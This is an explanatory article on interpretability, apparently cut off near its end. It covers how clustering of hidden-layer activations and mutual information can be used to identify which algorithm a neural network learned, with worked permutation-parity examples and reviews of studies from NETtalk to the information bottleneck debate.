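# Identifying a Neural Network's Algorithm from the Clustering of Its Hidden Representations

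## What does it mean to find a network's algorithm, and why look at clusters?

In an artificial neural network, the first layer receives numbers describing an input, each later layer combines the numbers from the layer before, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights, which set how strongly each number counts in a combination, until the answers are right often enough. No programmer writes the resulting procedure, and researchers can inspect every weight of a trained network without learning what steps it takes from input to answer. Interpretability is the field that tries to work out those steps.

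One older method compares the numbers that a layer partway through the network produces for different inputs. Inputs that produce almost the same numbers form a group. If two candidate procedures would group the inputs differently at that layer, the groups are evidence about which procedure the network learned.

### One function, several algorithms

We can compute 2x + 2 by doubling x and then adding 2, or by adding 1 to x and then doubling. Starting from 5, the first procedure passes through 10 and the second through 6, and both end at 12. The two procedures agree on every input, so we can't tell them apart from inputs and outputs alone. They compute the same function, meaning the same pairing of inputs with outputs, by different algorithms, meaning different sequences of intermediate quantities.

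Cognitive scientists often draw this line with David Marr's three levels of analysis, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises as what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. The middle level, the algorithm, is the one at issue here. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) cautions that neural networks blur the boundary between algorithm and implementation, the lowest level. In a network that "doubles first", for example, the doubling appears only as a regular relation between 2x and the joint activity of several units.

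Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that several algorithms may fit the training data equally well, and that we aren't told which one training picks. Two networks with equally good training scores can therefore give different outputs on inputs unlike their training data.

The 2x + 2 example comes from *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters, 2025), which describes two standard ways of attributing an algorithm to a network. Researchers can search the network for parts that correspond to the algorithm's steps, or they can reason from inputs and outputs alone. The search often fails, perhaps because the parts are too entangled to find. Reasoning from behaviour leaves too many candidate algorithms, even after researchers add tests on new inputs or measures such as reaction time.

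Their own experiment shows both difficulties. They trained 100 small networks on 2x + 2, for inputs between −50 and 50, and then retrained each one on pairs of new rules. Moving from "double, then add 2" to the rule 4x + 2 takes one changed step, while moving to 4x + 4 takes two. For "add 1, then double" it is the other way round. So whichever new rule a network picked up faster was a hint about its original steps. By this test 54 networks resembled adding first and 13 resembled doubling first, and the test left 33 undecided. Looking inside the same networks settled nothing. A linear decoder recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from all three hidden layers, as it had to, because each quantity is a linear function of the input. Comparing the networks by the pattern of distances among their internal activations did not separate the two types with any reliability either. (Nobody has an independent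 record of the steps these networks take, so the 54 and the 13 are attributions, not confirmed cases.)

The function 2x + 2 is close to a worst case for a method based on grouping. Doubling and adding 1 both keep different inputs different, so neither algorithm has a step at which inputs fall into groups. Clusters are informative when two algorithms discard different distinctions between inputs.

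### Six arrangements and two strategies

A small task with that property is to name the permutation parity of an arrangement of the letters A, B and C. An arrangement is even if you can reach it from ABC in an even number of swaps, and odd if you need an odd number. For instance, BCA is even because swapping A and B in ABC gives BAC, and then swapping A and C gives BCA. Different sequences of swaps can lead to the same arrangement, but the number of swaps is either even for all of them or odd for all of them.

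| Arrangement | Parity | A before B? | B before C? | A before C? | Reversals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ABC | even | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| BCA | even | no | yes | no | 2 |
| CAB | even | yes | no | no | 2 |
| ACB | odd | yes | no | yes | 1 |
| BAC | odd | no | yes | yes | 1 |
| CBA | odd | no | no | no | 3 |

The last column counts the "no" answers, which are the pairs in reversed order. Mathematicians call these pairs inversions. *PermuFormer* (2026), a paper on a transformer network trained on permutation problems, explains that the number of inversions is the permutation's length, and that its parity is whether that number is even or odd.

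A network could determine the parity by tracking swaps. It sorts the letters one swap at a time and keeps a flag, odd or even, that flips with each swap. Suppose it first swaps A with whatever letter is at the front. BAC and CBA both become ABC, and BCA and CAB both become ACB. From then on, the procedure treats BAC and CBA identically, and likewise BCA and CAB. It checks whether B and C still need a swap, flips the flag if so, and reports the flag.

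Alternatively, the network could use an ordering strategy, in which it answers the three yes-or-no questions in the table, counts the reversals, and reports whether the count is odd or even. After the network answers the questions, all six arrangements are still distinct, since no two rows have the same three answers. After it counts the reversals, ACB and BAC are interchangeable (one reversal each), and so are BCA and CAB (two each).

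| Stage | Groups of arrangements that the rest of the procedure can treat alike |
| --- | --- |
| Swap tracking, with A at the front | ABC / ACB / BAC, CBA / BCA, CAB |
| Pair comparison, before counting | all six separate |
| Pair comparison, after counting | ABC / ACB, BAC / BCA, CAB / CBA |
| Both strategies, at the answer | ABC, BCA, CAB / ACB, BAC, CBA |

The halfway stage of swap tracking and the counting stage each have four groups, of the same sizes, and both put BCA with CAB. But swap tracking puts BAC with CBA, while counting puts it with ACB. A researcher could therefore tell the two networks apart by checking what BAC is grouped with.

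### From activations to groups

A hidden layer is any layer between input and output. For each input, it produces a list of activations, one number per unit, called the input's hidden code. If the layer has 80 units, each code is a point in an 80-dimensional space, where distance has its ordinary geometric meaning. A cluster is a set of inputs whose codes lie close together. A complete definition also specifies how distance is measured and either a threshold or a clustering method.

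In k-means clustering, a common method, the researcher chooses the number of groups, k. The algorithm places k centres among the codes, assigns each code to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its assigned codes, and repeats the last two steps until no code changes group. It returns k groups even if the codes don't form distinct groups, and the choice of k can change the conclusion. For example, a layer might place the six arrangements along a line by their number of reversals: 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3. With k = 4, the method finds the four counting groups. With k = 2, it splits the line in the middle, putting ABC, ACB and BAC in one group and BCA, CAB and CBA in the other, so both groups mix odd and even arrangements. Someone who ran only k = 2 might conclude that the layer's codes were unrelated to parity.

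We compare the clusters with a partition, which divides the inputs into groups so that each input is in exactly one. Odd against even is a partition of the six arrangements. So is "A before B" against "B before A", but each of its groups contains both even and odd arrangements. Two of the three arrangements with A before B are even, as is one of the three with B before A, so knowing the order of A and B provides only about 0.08 of the one bit needed to determine the parity. One partition refines another if each of its groups lies entirely within one of the other's groups. The four counting groups refine odd against even because each contains arrangements of only one parity. If a layer's clusters refine the parity partition, the layer has all the information needed for the answer, though perhaps not yet in a form that the output can use.

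### The inference, and what licenses it

With these terms, the argument from clusters to an algorithm has four steps.

1. List the candidate algorithms for the task.
2. For each candidate, derive which inputs it can treat alike at some intermediate stage, and which it must keep apart.
3. Record the hidden codes for all inputs, or a fair sample, and cluster them layer by layer.
4. Compare the clusters with the derived partitions, and drop the candidates that do not fit.

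The comparison can identify the network's procedure only if step 1 listed it. Otherwise, it will favour whichever listed candidate happens to resemble that procedure.

Merging is also stronger evidence than separation. If two inputs have exactly the same code at some layer, and no connection skips that layer, then everything downstream is the same for both, which rules out any candidate that still needs to distinguish them. Separation is less informative because a trained layer may keep distinctions that nothing later uses. For example, a layer might follow the swap-tracking strategy, which does not need the difference between BAC and CBA, and still show six clusters instead of four. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows mathematically that, in linear networks with two layers of weights, the same function can come from different hidden representations and the same representations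 can support different functions. In practice, researchers rely on the empirical observation that training tends to pull together inputs that the task does not require the network to distinguish.

The network's inputs and outputs don't help in choosing among candidate algorithms. Similarities between inputs depend only on how the experimenter encoded them. Suppose nine input units represent an arrangement of three letters, with one unit for each letter in each position, so that three are switched on at a time. Two arrangements of the same parity never share a letter in the same position, while two of opposite parity always share exactly one. Arrangements of the same parity are therefore further apart (about 2.45) than arrangements of opposite parity (2) in every network that uses this encoding. Any two networks that answer correctly also give the same outputs, so grouping those outputs into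 odd and even only restates the function that both networks compute.

The same goes for hidden layers very near the end. Both strategies would produce odd and even clusters there, so finding those clusters is little evidence of which strategy the network uses. If the strategies predict different clusters anywhere, they do so in the layers in between.

The groups can change a lot with depth. In *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, Doimo (2025) followed the codes of photographs through ResNet152, an image classifier with 152 layers. Doimo defined clusters as peaks in the density of codes, which avoids fixing their number in advance. By layer 34 the codes formed a single peak, because the early layers had removed structure in the images that was of no use for classification. At layer 97 there were two peaks, animals and objects, and peaks for the final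 classes emerged only around layer 140. The changes were abrupt and happened in a few layers near the output. A researcher who sampled only layer 34 and the last layer would have missed the animal and object stage. In a Vision Transformer, an image classifier with a different design, the peaks appeared as early as the middle of the network, so there is no standard depth at which to look.

### Reading a code and changing it

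Researchers throughout this literature use two other tools alongside clustering. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from hidden codes. In Levine's example, a sentence begins "The keys on the table", and a probe for grammatical number takes a weighted sum of the activations at the last word. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the probe predicts a plural subject.

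A representation can contain information that a linear probe fails to find. In the line of reversal counts above, the even arrangements sit at 0 and 2 and the odd ones at 1 and 3, so no single threshold separates them, even though the position determines the parity. Something like this may explain a result in *PermuFormer*. A linear probe could recover a permutation's length from the model's initial representation of the problem, but could recover the parity only later, while the model was generating its output. The paper warns that the parity information may have been present earlier in a form that linear probes miss.

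A successful probe does not prove that the network uses the quantity, either. The quantity may only be correlated with what the network uses, as the decoders for x + 1 and 2x showed. Testing for use requires an intervention. In activation patching, researchers replace all or part of a hidden code with the one from another input and see whether the output changes. *PatchLens* (2026) illustrates this with two language model prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Researchers run the Colosseum prompt but overwrite the activation at one layer and one position with its value from the Eiffel Tower prompt. If the answer moves from Rome towards Paris, that activation was enough to carry the difference between the prompts. For the six arrangements, researchers would swap the codes of BAC and CBA at a layer where they cluster, and the answer should not change.

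### NETtalk and Elman's word classes

Researchers began clustering hidden codes soon after they could train networks with hidden layers. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, built NETtalk, a network with 80 hidden units that received seven letters of text and gave the speech sound of the middle one. They averaged the hidden codes for each of 79 letter-sound pairs and arranged the averages into a tree by hierarchical clustering, which joins the closest items first and then joins groups into larger groups. Vowels and consonants separated completely. Within those groups, vowels clustered mainly by letter, while consonants clustered more by similarity of sound. Three networks with different random starting weights ended with completely different weights but nearly the same tree. Sejnowski and Rosenberg took this to show that a network's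 stable properties lie in groups of units and should not be expected in single units or connections. Their conclusion is still a good reason to study codes instead of weights. The tree itself calls for some caution, because the output units described each sound by articulatory features such as voicing and vowel height, so part of the grouping may come from the answers the researchers specified.

Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, ruled out similarity between input codes as the source of the clusters. His network read a stream of two- and three-word sentences and predicted each next word, using 150 hidden units that also received a copy of their own previous activations. The input codes for the 29 words were all equally distant from each other, so the code for "cat" was no closer to the code for "dog" than to the code for "eat". After training, Elman averaged the hidden codes of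 each word over all its contexts and clustered the 29 averages into a tree. The tree divided verbs from nouns, then animate from inanimate nouns, then humans from animals. It also divided the verbs by whether they take an object. He concluded that a network could extract word classes from word order alone. When he replaced "man" with a new word, "zog", without further training, the averaged code for "zog" took the place of "man" in the tree.

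A footnote in the same paper reports an objection from Tony Plate. A hidden code in such a network depends heavily on the preceding words, and words of one class follow similar words, so a word's average code over contexts would resemble those of other words in its class even if the network had learned nothing. The remedy is to cluster the codes for individual occurrences, which should lie closer to those for other occurrences of the same word than to those for different words. *Finding Linguistic Structure with Recurrent Neural Networks* later found that many different measures gave similar clusters, which appeared to be implicit in the statistics of the sequences. The word classes are therefore unlikely to be an accident of one clustering method, but this finding doesn't answer Plate's objection. Clusters of individual codes are also useful in recurrent networks because each may correspond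 to a state of a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that moves between them as it reads symbols.

Both studies found what a network distinguishes, which is less than finding how it computes. Neither started with rival procedures and tested which one the clusters supported.

A recent example comes closer to that question, though only on a toy problem. *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes* (Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla, 2026) reduces each hidden neuron to on or off and lists the resulting patterns for each class. Its small example is XOR, which is true when exactly one of two bits is a one, and so computes the parity of a two-bit string. One hidden neuron switches on when at least one bit is a one and the other only when both are, so the hidden layer in effect counts the ones. The inputs 10 and 01 therefore share a hidden code, while 00 and 11 have different codes even though they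 have the same answer. A different network could have one hidden neuron for 10 and another for 01, and then 00 and 11 would share a code while 10 and 01 would not. The two networks give identical outputs, but they can be distinguished by how their hidden layers group the inputs.

Yerrapati and colleagues also apply the method to a network with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and observe that images of the same digit tend to have similar codes. They don't quantify how much more similar these codes are than the codes of different digits. Images of two handwritten threes already resemble each other, so some of the similarity may come directly from the input.

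## What does mutual information with a grouping of the inputs tell us?

Researchers can compare clusters with a partition by eye when there are only six arrangements, but they need a number for a layer tested on thousands of inputs. A common choice is mutual information, which measures, in bits, how much knowing an input's cluster reduces uncertainty about its group in the partition. It is easy to compute once the clusters are formed, but forming them requires choosing a resolution, and that choice causes much of the trouble with the method.

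### Entropy and shared bits

Entropy measures how uncertain we are about which group an input belongs to. If the groups of a partition P have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, its entropy is

H(P) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

Two equally likely groups have an entropy of 1 bit, the information in the answer to one fair yes-or-no question. Six equally likely groups have an entropy of log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits.

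Let C be the label of the cluster that an input falls into, and let H(P|C) be the average uncertainty about the group that remains once we know the cluster. The mutual information is the uncertainty that the cluster removes:

I(C;P) = H(P) − H(P|C) = Σ p(c,g) log₂ [ p(c,g) / (p(c) p(g)) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of a cluster c and a group g. It is 0 if the cluster reveals nothing about the group. It equals H(P) if the clusters refine the partition, because then the cluster settles the group completely.

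The formula depends only on which inputs are grouped together, so renaming the clusters or moving them around in space changes nothing. *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) states more generally that any reversible recoding of either variable leaves their mutual information unchanged. It also points out that shuffling a finite set of inputs among themselves has no effect, so mutual information alone can't distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one.

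For the same reason, mutual information can't distinguish between the two ways of computing 2x + 2. Both keep every input distinct at every step, so both have the maximum mutual information with every partition at every layer.

If each layer receives only the output of the layer before, a later layer can't contain more information about a partition of the inputs than an earlier one (the data processing inequality). But the measured information between the clusters and the partition can rise from layer to layer. This happens when the network moves the groups further apart, so that clusters formed at a fixed resolution pick up a distinction that earlier layers already contained.

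### The six arrangements in bits

The following calculations are illustrative and use idealised codes, not measurements from a trained network. We assume the six arrangements of A, B and C are equally likely. Parity splits them into two groups of three, and so does whether A comes before B, so each partition has an entropy of 1 bit.

Suppose a layer's two clusters are exactly "A before B" and "B before A". In each cluster, two thirds of the arrangements have the same parity, so knowing the cluster leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty about parity. The mutual information between the clusters and parity is therefore 1 − 0.918 = 0.082 bits. It is the same for the other two pairwise orders, "B before C" and "A before C".

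These small amounts of information don't simply add up. Any two of the pairwise orders together provide 0.333 bits about parity, and all three provide the full 1 bit. Someone who checked the orders one at a time would conclude that each was nearly irrelevant to parity, even though together they determine it.

The table compares several possible sets of clusters with both partitions. The last column gives the average score that clusters of the same sizes would get against a random division of the arrangements into two groups of three.

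| Clusters at the layer | Bits shared with parity | Bits shared with "A before B" | Bits expected by chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Odd / even | 1 | 0.082 | 0.174 |
| A before B / B before A | 0.082 | 1 | 0.174 |
| B before C / C before B | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.174 |
| Swap tracking, halfway (four groups) | 1 | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Number of reversals (four groups) | 1 | 0.333 | 0.6 |
| All six separate | 1 | 1 | 1 |

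If the layer keeps all six codes separate, the score is 1 bit for both partitions and for any other division into three and three, so the measure can't distinguish between them.

The halfway stage of swap tracking and the count of reversals each have one full bit of mutual information with parity, so parity can't separate these two strategies. Grouping the inputs by whether A comes before B can separate them, because swap tracking joins BAC and CBA, which both have B before A, while counting joins BAC and ACB, which have A and B in different orders. A researcher needs a partition on which the candidate algorithms disagree, and the correct answer to the task is usually a poor choice. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that minimising the standard training loss for classification implies maximising the mutual information between the categories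 and the activity just before the output. The answer partition is therefore also a poor choice because successful training produces a high score with it in a late layer, whatever the algorithm.

### A hexagon and a prism

Real layers produce points in space, and a clustering method has to sort them into groups. The arrangement of the points can determine which groups the method finds.

A layer could have three units, one for each of the questions "A before B?", "B before C?" and "A before C?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. ABC then has the code (1, 1, 1) and BCA has (0, 1, 0). The codes for the six arrangements occupy six of the eight corners of a cube. The two empty corners stand for contradictions, such as A before B, B before C and C before A. The occupied corners form a zigzagging hexagon in the order ABC, ACB, CAB, CBA, BCA, BAC and back to ABC. Each step around it swaps two neighbouring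 letters, so odd and even arrangements alternate.

K-means with two clusters (2-means) searches for the split with the smallest total squared distance between codes and their cluster centres. There are three ways to cut the hexagon into two runs of three neighbouring corners. These are the three pairwise orders, and each gives a total of 2.67. The parity split, which groups every other corner, gives 4. So 2-means returns a pairwise order, even though the layer determines parity completely.

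The three cuts tie, so which one it returns depends on where the centres start. If a run happens to find "B before C" and the researcher tests the clusters against "A before B", the score is 0.082 bits, and the researcher may conclude that the layer doesn't represent the order of A and B. It does, on a unit of its own. (A single run can also get stuck on a split of two against four, with a total of 3, which is a good reason to restart the method several times and keep the best result.)

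The result is different for a triangular prism, with the three even arrangements at the corners of one triangle and the three odd ones at the corners of an identical triangle directly above. Researchers have also found this shape in transformers. If the prism's height equals the side of its base, and we take that length as 1, the parity split has a total of 2 and the next best split has a total of 2.5. So 2-means splits the arrangements by parity, and the score is 1 bit.

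But once the height falls below about 0.82 of the base side, the best split puts one even arrangement and the odd one directly above it in one cluster, and the remaining four in the other. Each cluster then contains as many odd arrangements as even ones, so the mutual information drops from 1 bit to 0. Parity is still in the code, since a threshold on height separates the two triangles perfectly.

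### A successful parity probe on an ordering code

Since clustering can miss a distinction that a threshold finds, one might turn to a linear probe instead. On the hexagon, the probe has the opposite fault. Call the three answers a, b and c in the order above and compute

2a + 2b − 1.5c − 1.

This is 1.5 for ABC, 1 for BCA and CAB, −0.5 for ACB and BAC, and −1 for CBA. It is positive for exactly the even arrangements, so a linear probe could read parity from this layer without error. But the layer only compares letters pair by pair, and it has no parity unit and does not track swaps.

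The formula works because two of the eight combinations of answers are contradictory and never occur, leaving two corners empty. If all eight could occur, no linear formula would give their parity, but the remaining six happen to be separable. A linear probe can read four of the ten ways to divide the six arrangements into three and three from this code, namely the three pairwise orders and parity, so its success with parity is not unusual.

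The linear probe is even more misleading after the next step of the ordering strategy, in which the network adds up the reversals on a single unit, so the probe can no longer decode parity. A researcher following the probe through the layers would see parity appear, vanish and reappear at the output, even though the network moved steadily towards the answer.

### Normalising and correcting for chance

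The raw score depends on how many groups the partition has, so researchers often rescale it. Dividing by H(P) gives the fraction of the uncertainty about the partition that the clusters remove. Dividing by √(H(C) H(P)) also lowers the score when the clusters are finer than the partition. With six separate codes, a score of 1 bit becomes 0.62 for both parity and "A before B", so normalising doesn't help to choose between them.

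A correction for chance deals with a different problem. Random clusters share some information with any partition, and the amount varies from case to case. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2009), in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*, asked whether measures of this kind need such a correction. They found that the average score between random partitions is not constant, and that it tends to vary more when there are few data points per cluster. Vinh and colleagues then derived a formula for the expected score, assuming that chance keeps the group sizes and shuffles their members. The adjusted mutual information is

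(I − expected I) / (upper limit − expected I),

where one common choice of upper limit is the larger of the two entropies. Identical partitions score 1, and a match no better than chance scores 0.

A random split of the six arrangements into two groups of three matches parity one time in ten, scoring 1 bit, and otherwise scores 0.082 bits. The average is 0.174 bits. The 0.082 bits between "A before B" and parity is therefore below the chance average, not evidence of a weak connection, and the adjusted score is −0.11. With six separate clusters, the expected and observed scores are both 1 bit, so the adjusted score is 0 for both partitions, which describes the evidence much better than the raw score of 1.

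The adjusted Rand index applies the same idea to pairs of inputs, by counting the pairs that both groupings put together or both keep apart. It also gives −0.11 for "A before B" and parity. Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2016) note in *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures* that there is little guidance on which of the two to use, and users often use both.

Even a perfect match is weak evidence when there are only six inputs. The six arrangements can be divided into two equal clusters in ten ways, so a layer that divided them at random would match parity one time in ten. With four letters, there are 24 arrangements and 1,352,078 ways to divide them into halves, so a perfect match would be unlikely to be due to chance.

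### Choosing a resolution

Activations are continuous, so two inputs rarely have exactly the same hidden code. The researcher therefore has to decide how close two codes must be to belong to the same cluster.

Binning divides each unit's range into intervals and puts two inputs in the same cluster if their activations fall into the same interval on every unit. The number of possible clusters grows exponentially with the number of units, so a layer of ten units with 30 intervals each has 30¹⁰ possible clusters, about 590 trillion. Unless the activations bunch together, nearly every input will be alone in its cluster.

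A distance tolerance joins codes that are less than some amount apart. But x can be close enough to y, and y to z, while x and z are too far apart, so the resulting clusters can depend on the order in which the program visits the inputs.

The researcher chooses the number of clusters in k-means, and the hexagon and the prism show how much the shape of the code matters once that number is set.

Some estimators use the distance between each code and its nearest neighbours instead of clusters. These can fail when the inputs in a cluster all have exactly the same code. In five small networks trained on breast cancer data, *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) found that between 23% and 78% of the test inputs shared one code, because every unit in an earlier layer output zero for them. The distance from each of these codes to its nearest neighbours was therefore zero,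 and the estimator returned values as low as −3.07 bits, although mutual information can't be negative.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known debate about such measurements concerned training. It began when Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby tracked, as small networks learned, how much information each layer's code had about the input and about the correct label.

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby used strings of 12 bits as inputs, with all 4,096 possible strings equally likely. A rule labelled each string yes or no by treating its bits as points on a sphere and ignoring rotations. This symmetry divided the inputs into 64 groups, each with a single label, so a layer needed at most 6 of the 12 bits of input information. They used networks with up to seven hidden layers of tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. To compute the information, they divided this range into 30 equal bins, and they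 repeated the calculation for 50 random initialisations.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported two phases of training. The layers gained information about the label during a short first phase, then lost information about the input during a much longer second phase, when the training error was already small. They called this loss compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent (training on small random batches). They believed it largely explained why deep networks don't overfit.

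If that were true in general, we could expect a trained network to discard any information its task doesn't require, and we would have strong grounds for inferring its algorithm from which inputs it merges.

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, argued that the claims about the two phases, the link from compression to good performance on new inputs, and the role of randomness do not hold in general. They traced the compression phase largely to the activation function. The tanh curve is nearly flat at both ends, and with 30 bins the top bin covers every output above 0.933. A unit's output falls in that bin whenever its weighted sum exceeds about 1.7, whether the sum is 2 or 200. As the sums grow during training, more inputs end up in the outermost bins, and the binned information falls. ReLU units, which output the weighted sum when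 it is positive and 0 otherwise, have no upper limit on their output, and ReLU networks did not generally show the compression phase.

Saxe and colleagues also reproduced the compression findings with training that uses the full data set at every step, so the randomness of small batches can't be the cause. They also describe a case in which part of the input was irrelevant to the task. The hidden layers compressed the irrelevant part while they were learning the task, yet the total information about the input could rise throughout. This is a reason to measure information about chosen partitions, because a single total for the whole input can hide a loss in one distinction behind a gain in another.

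In *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2019) showed that the rises and falls in the earlier plots came from the binning. In a network without random noise, with tanh or a similar activation function and a finite set of inputs, different inputs get different codes for practically every setting of the weights. The code therefore contains all 12 bits of information about which of the 4,096 inputs it came from, and this value stays constant during training. When Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller and smaller bins, the curves approached 12 bits. For continuous inputs, the true value is infinite, so it can't track changes during training either.

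They then made the question meaningful by adding a small amount of random noise to every hidden unit. Two codes that are closer together than the noise become hard to tell apart, so the information is roughly the logarithm of the number of clusters that remain distinguishable. Small amounts of noise had little effect on accuracy. On handwritten digits, the network made about 51 errors with noise of standard deviation 0.1, compared with 50 without noise.

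One of their examples has a single unit and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, of which only 3 has the positive label. If the four codes are distinguishable, they carry 2 bits of information about the input. If training pushed the three codes with the same label so close together that noise made them indistinguishable, about 0.81 bits would remain. In larger networks, too, the amount of information tracked the degree of clustering, whether or not that amount fell over time.

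Goldfeld and colleagues found that clusters also form in ordinary networks without noise and showed that the binned estimate measures this clustering. They also presented evidence that compression may not cause networks to perform well on new inputs.

This is fairly good news for a researcher interested in algorithms, because the method needs clusters and the clustering behind the earlier measurements was real. But a fall in binned information doesn't establish that the network has discarded a distinction. The difference between two inputs in the same bin is still there at a smaller scale, and a later layer with large enough weights could recover it. Merged inputs can rule out an algorithm only if their codes are identical, or so close that no later layer responds to the difference.

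### When every input has its own cluster

*Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* tries to remove the choice of resolution. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off. Inputs with the same on-off pattern in all layers up to a given one form a region, and within a region the network applies a single linear formula. The paper uses these regions as the clusters, much as Yerrapati and colleagues did with their on-off codes, so there is no bin width or number of clusters to choose.

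We can estimate I(C;P) from N inputs by using n(c,g)/N, the fraction that lie in region c and have label g, as the joint probability of c and g. Across 75 small networks, these estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with those from binning and 0.92 with those from k-means. But as the paper notes, estimators can agree because they share a bias.

The comparison also shows how much binning estimates depend on the settings used. On handwritten digits, estimates from binning with eight bins per unit and a standard correction for small samples had a correlation of 0.69 with the region estimates. With 30 bins and the same correction, the correlation was −0.89, so the choice of setting could have greatly changed how the same networks were ranked.

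Grouping inputs by region avoids that choice, but the score still saturates. As networks get wider, the number of possible patterns grows rapidly, until nearly every input is alone in its region. The score then reaches its maximum, the entropy of the labels, whatever the network has learned. The "all six separate" row of the table shows the same effect on a smaller scale. In breast cancer networks with three layers of 25 units, the 114 test inputs occupied about 103 regions on average, and the score was 0.949 bits, the maximum possible.

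Statistical corrections did not fix the estimate. The Miller–Madow correction subtracts an amount that grows with the number of clusters. In layers where the number of regions exceeded 30% of the number of inputs, it subtracted 3.7 bits on average, which made the average estimate negative. Where that ratio exceeded 90%, three other corrections left the estimate within 0.07 bits of the ceiling on average, so it was still uninformative.

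Repeating the experiment does not reveal the bias either. Estimates from networks trained from different random starts varied by 0.148 bits when there were few regions and by only 0.025 bits when there were many, which is when the estimate was most biased. The paper therefore reports the ratio of regions to inputs with every score, and studies that use other clustering methods could easily do the same.

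It also tries merging regions whose linear formulas are nearly the same. For networks with 15 units per layer, this put the estimate 0.27 to 0.43 bits below the ceiling on the larger inputs. With 50 units per layer it made almost no difference, because nearly every region had a different formula. Merging again requires choosing a tolerance, and the result again depends on the order in which the regions are visited. At a typical tolerance, changing the order moved the score by up to 0.15 bits.

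### Shuffled labels, and what the inputs already contain

Two different controls involve shuffled labels. In one, the researcher keeps the network and its clusters, shuffles the partition's labels many times, and recalculates the score each time. This gives the chance level, as in the last column of the arrangements table. If the score is saturated, the shuffled scores will be as high as the real one.

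The other control is to retrain the network on shuffled labels and measure how well its clusters match the true labels, which tests whether the match came from learning. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* reports this control for a synthetic data set of points in a plane, with seven classes and a label entropy of 2.639 bits.

| Units per layer (three layers) | Training labels | Accuracy on true labels | Bits shared with true labels |
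| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | true | 97.9% | 1.949 |
| 5 | shuffled | 19.6% | 1.411 |
| 25 | true | 99.5% | 2.535 |
| 25 | shuffled | 15.9% | 2.433 |

The wide networks trained on shuffled labels scored almost as high as those that had learned the task. They had only about one occupied region for every four test inputs, so saturation was not complete. The points of each class lie close together in the plane, so any fine division of the plane tends to separate the classes. Shuffling the labels lowered the narrow networks' scores more, but they still scored nearly three-quarters as high as those that had learned the task.

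If the six arrangements are encoded with one input unit for each letter in each position, 2-means on the raw inputs separates two arrangements that have the same letter in the same place, such as ABC and ACB, from the other four. Every such pair contains one odd and one even arrangement, so the split shares 0 bits with parity. If 2-means found parity clusters in a hidden layer, they could not simply be left over from this encoding. But A comes first in both ABC and ACB, so the split that separates them from the other four already shares 0.46 bits with "A before B". Some of the information that a hidden layer's clusters share with "A before B" could therefore come from the encoding.

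### Hidden neurons and a physicists' variable

Roxlo and Reece (2018), in *Opening the black box of neural nets*, used mutual information to test whether a network had arrived at the same intermediate quantity as human experts. Their network distinguished simulated particle collisions that produce stops, hypothetical partners of the top quark, from background collisions, which mostly produce ordinary top quarks. It had 11 hidden layers, took 19 numbers per collision as input, and was trained on about 2 million stop collisions and 8 million background collisions.

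Physicists already had a variable for this task, called m_T2. Some particles escape the detector, leaving missing momentum. To calculate m_T2, physicists divide the missing momentum between two unseen particles in whichever way makes the larger of two mass estimates as small as possible. The result can't exceed the mass of the W boson if neutrinos from two W bosons account for all the missing momentum, but it can in stop events.

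Roxlo and Reece compared m_T2 with the most influential neuron in each of three layers, dividing the mutual information by √(H(C) H(P)) as above, so that a score of 1 would mean each quantity determines the other. The scores were 0.31 in layer 2, 0.31 in layer 3 and 0.20 in layer 5. For the plain amount of missing momentum, they were 0.13, 0.14 and 0.22. The neurons also seemed to switch on only when m_T2 exceeded the W mass. The network seemed to have found something like the physicists' variable in the earlier layers and then moved to something else.

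They then examined the layer 2 neuron without reference to m_T2, by varying one input at a time to see which mattered and by searching for artificial inputs that strongly activated it. The neuron responded to large missing momentum together with two energetic leptons (electrons or muons) pointing away from that momentum. A weighted sum of just five inputs reproduced its behaviour fairly well, with no search over ways to divide the missing momentum. The network did slightly better than a simple cut-off on m_T2, with an estimated significance of 1.72 against 1.56.

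So a score of 0.31 was compatible with both computing m_T2 and using a much simpler rule that tends to pick the same events. Mutual information was useful for locating a neuron worth studying, but finding out what the neuron computed required other methods.

A neuron may also contain information that never reaches the output. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a neuron can copy another's state without influencing the result. Their measure, relay information, is the information shared by the input class, the network's output and a chosen set of hidden neurons, given the states of the remaining neurons. Even with this measure, if two sets of neurons contain the same information, a search that removes neurons one at a time can't tell which set matters, because removing a neuron from either set loses nothing.

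### An inconclusive comparison of simple and random rules

In a short research sprint, a small team tried to use mutual information to decide when two networks do the same thing internally. They trained some networks to return the first bit of a five-bit string, and others to return a random but fixed bit for each of the 32 strings, which they practically have to memorise. The team expected the networks with random labels to resemble each other more than the first-bit networks did, because there are many ways to copy a bit but essentially one way to memorise a list.

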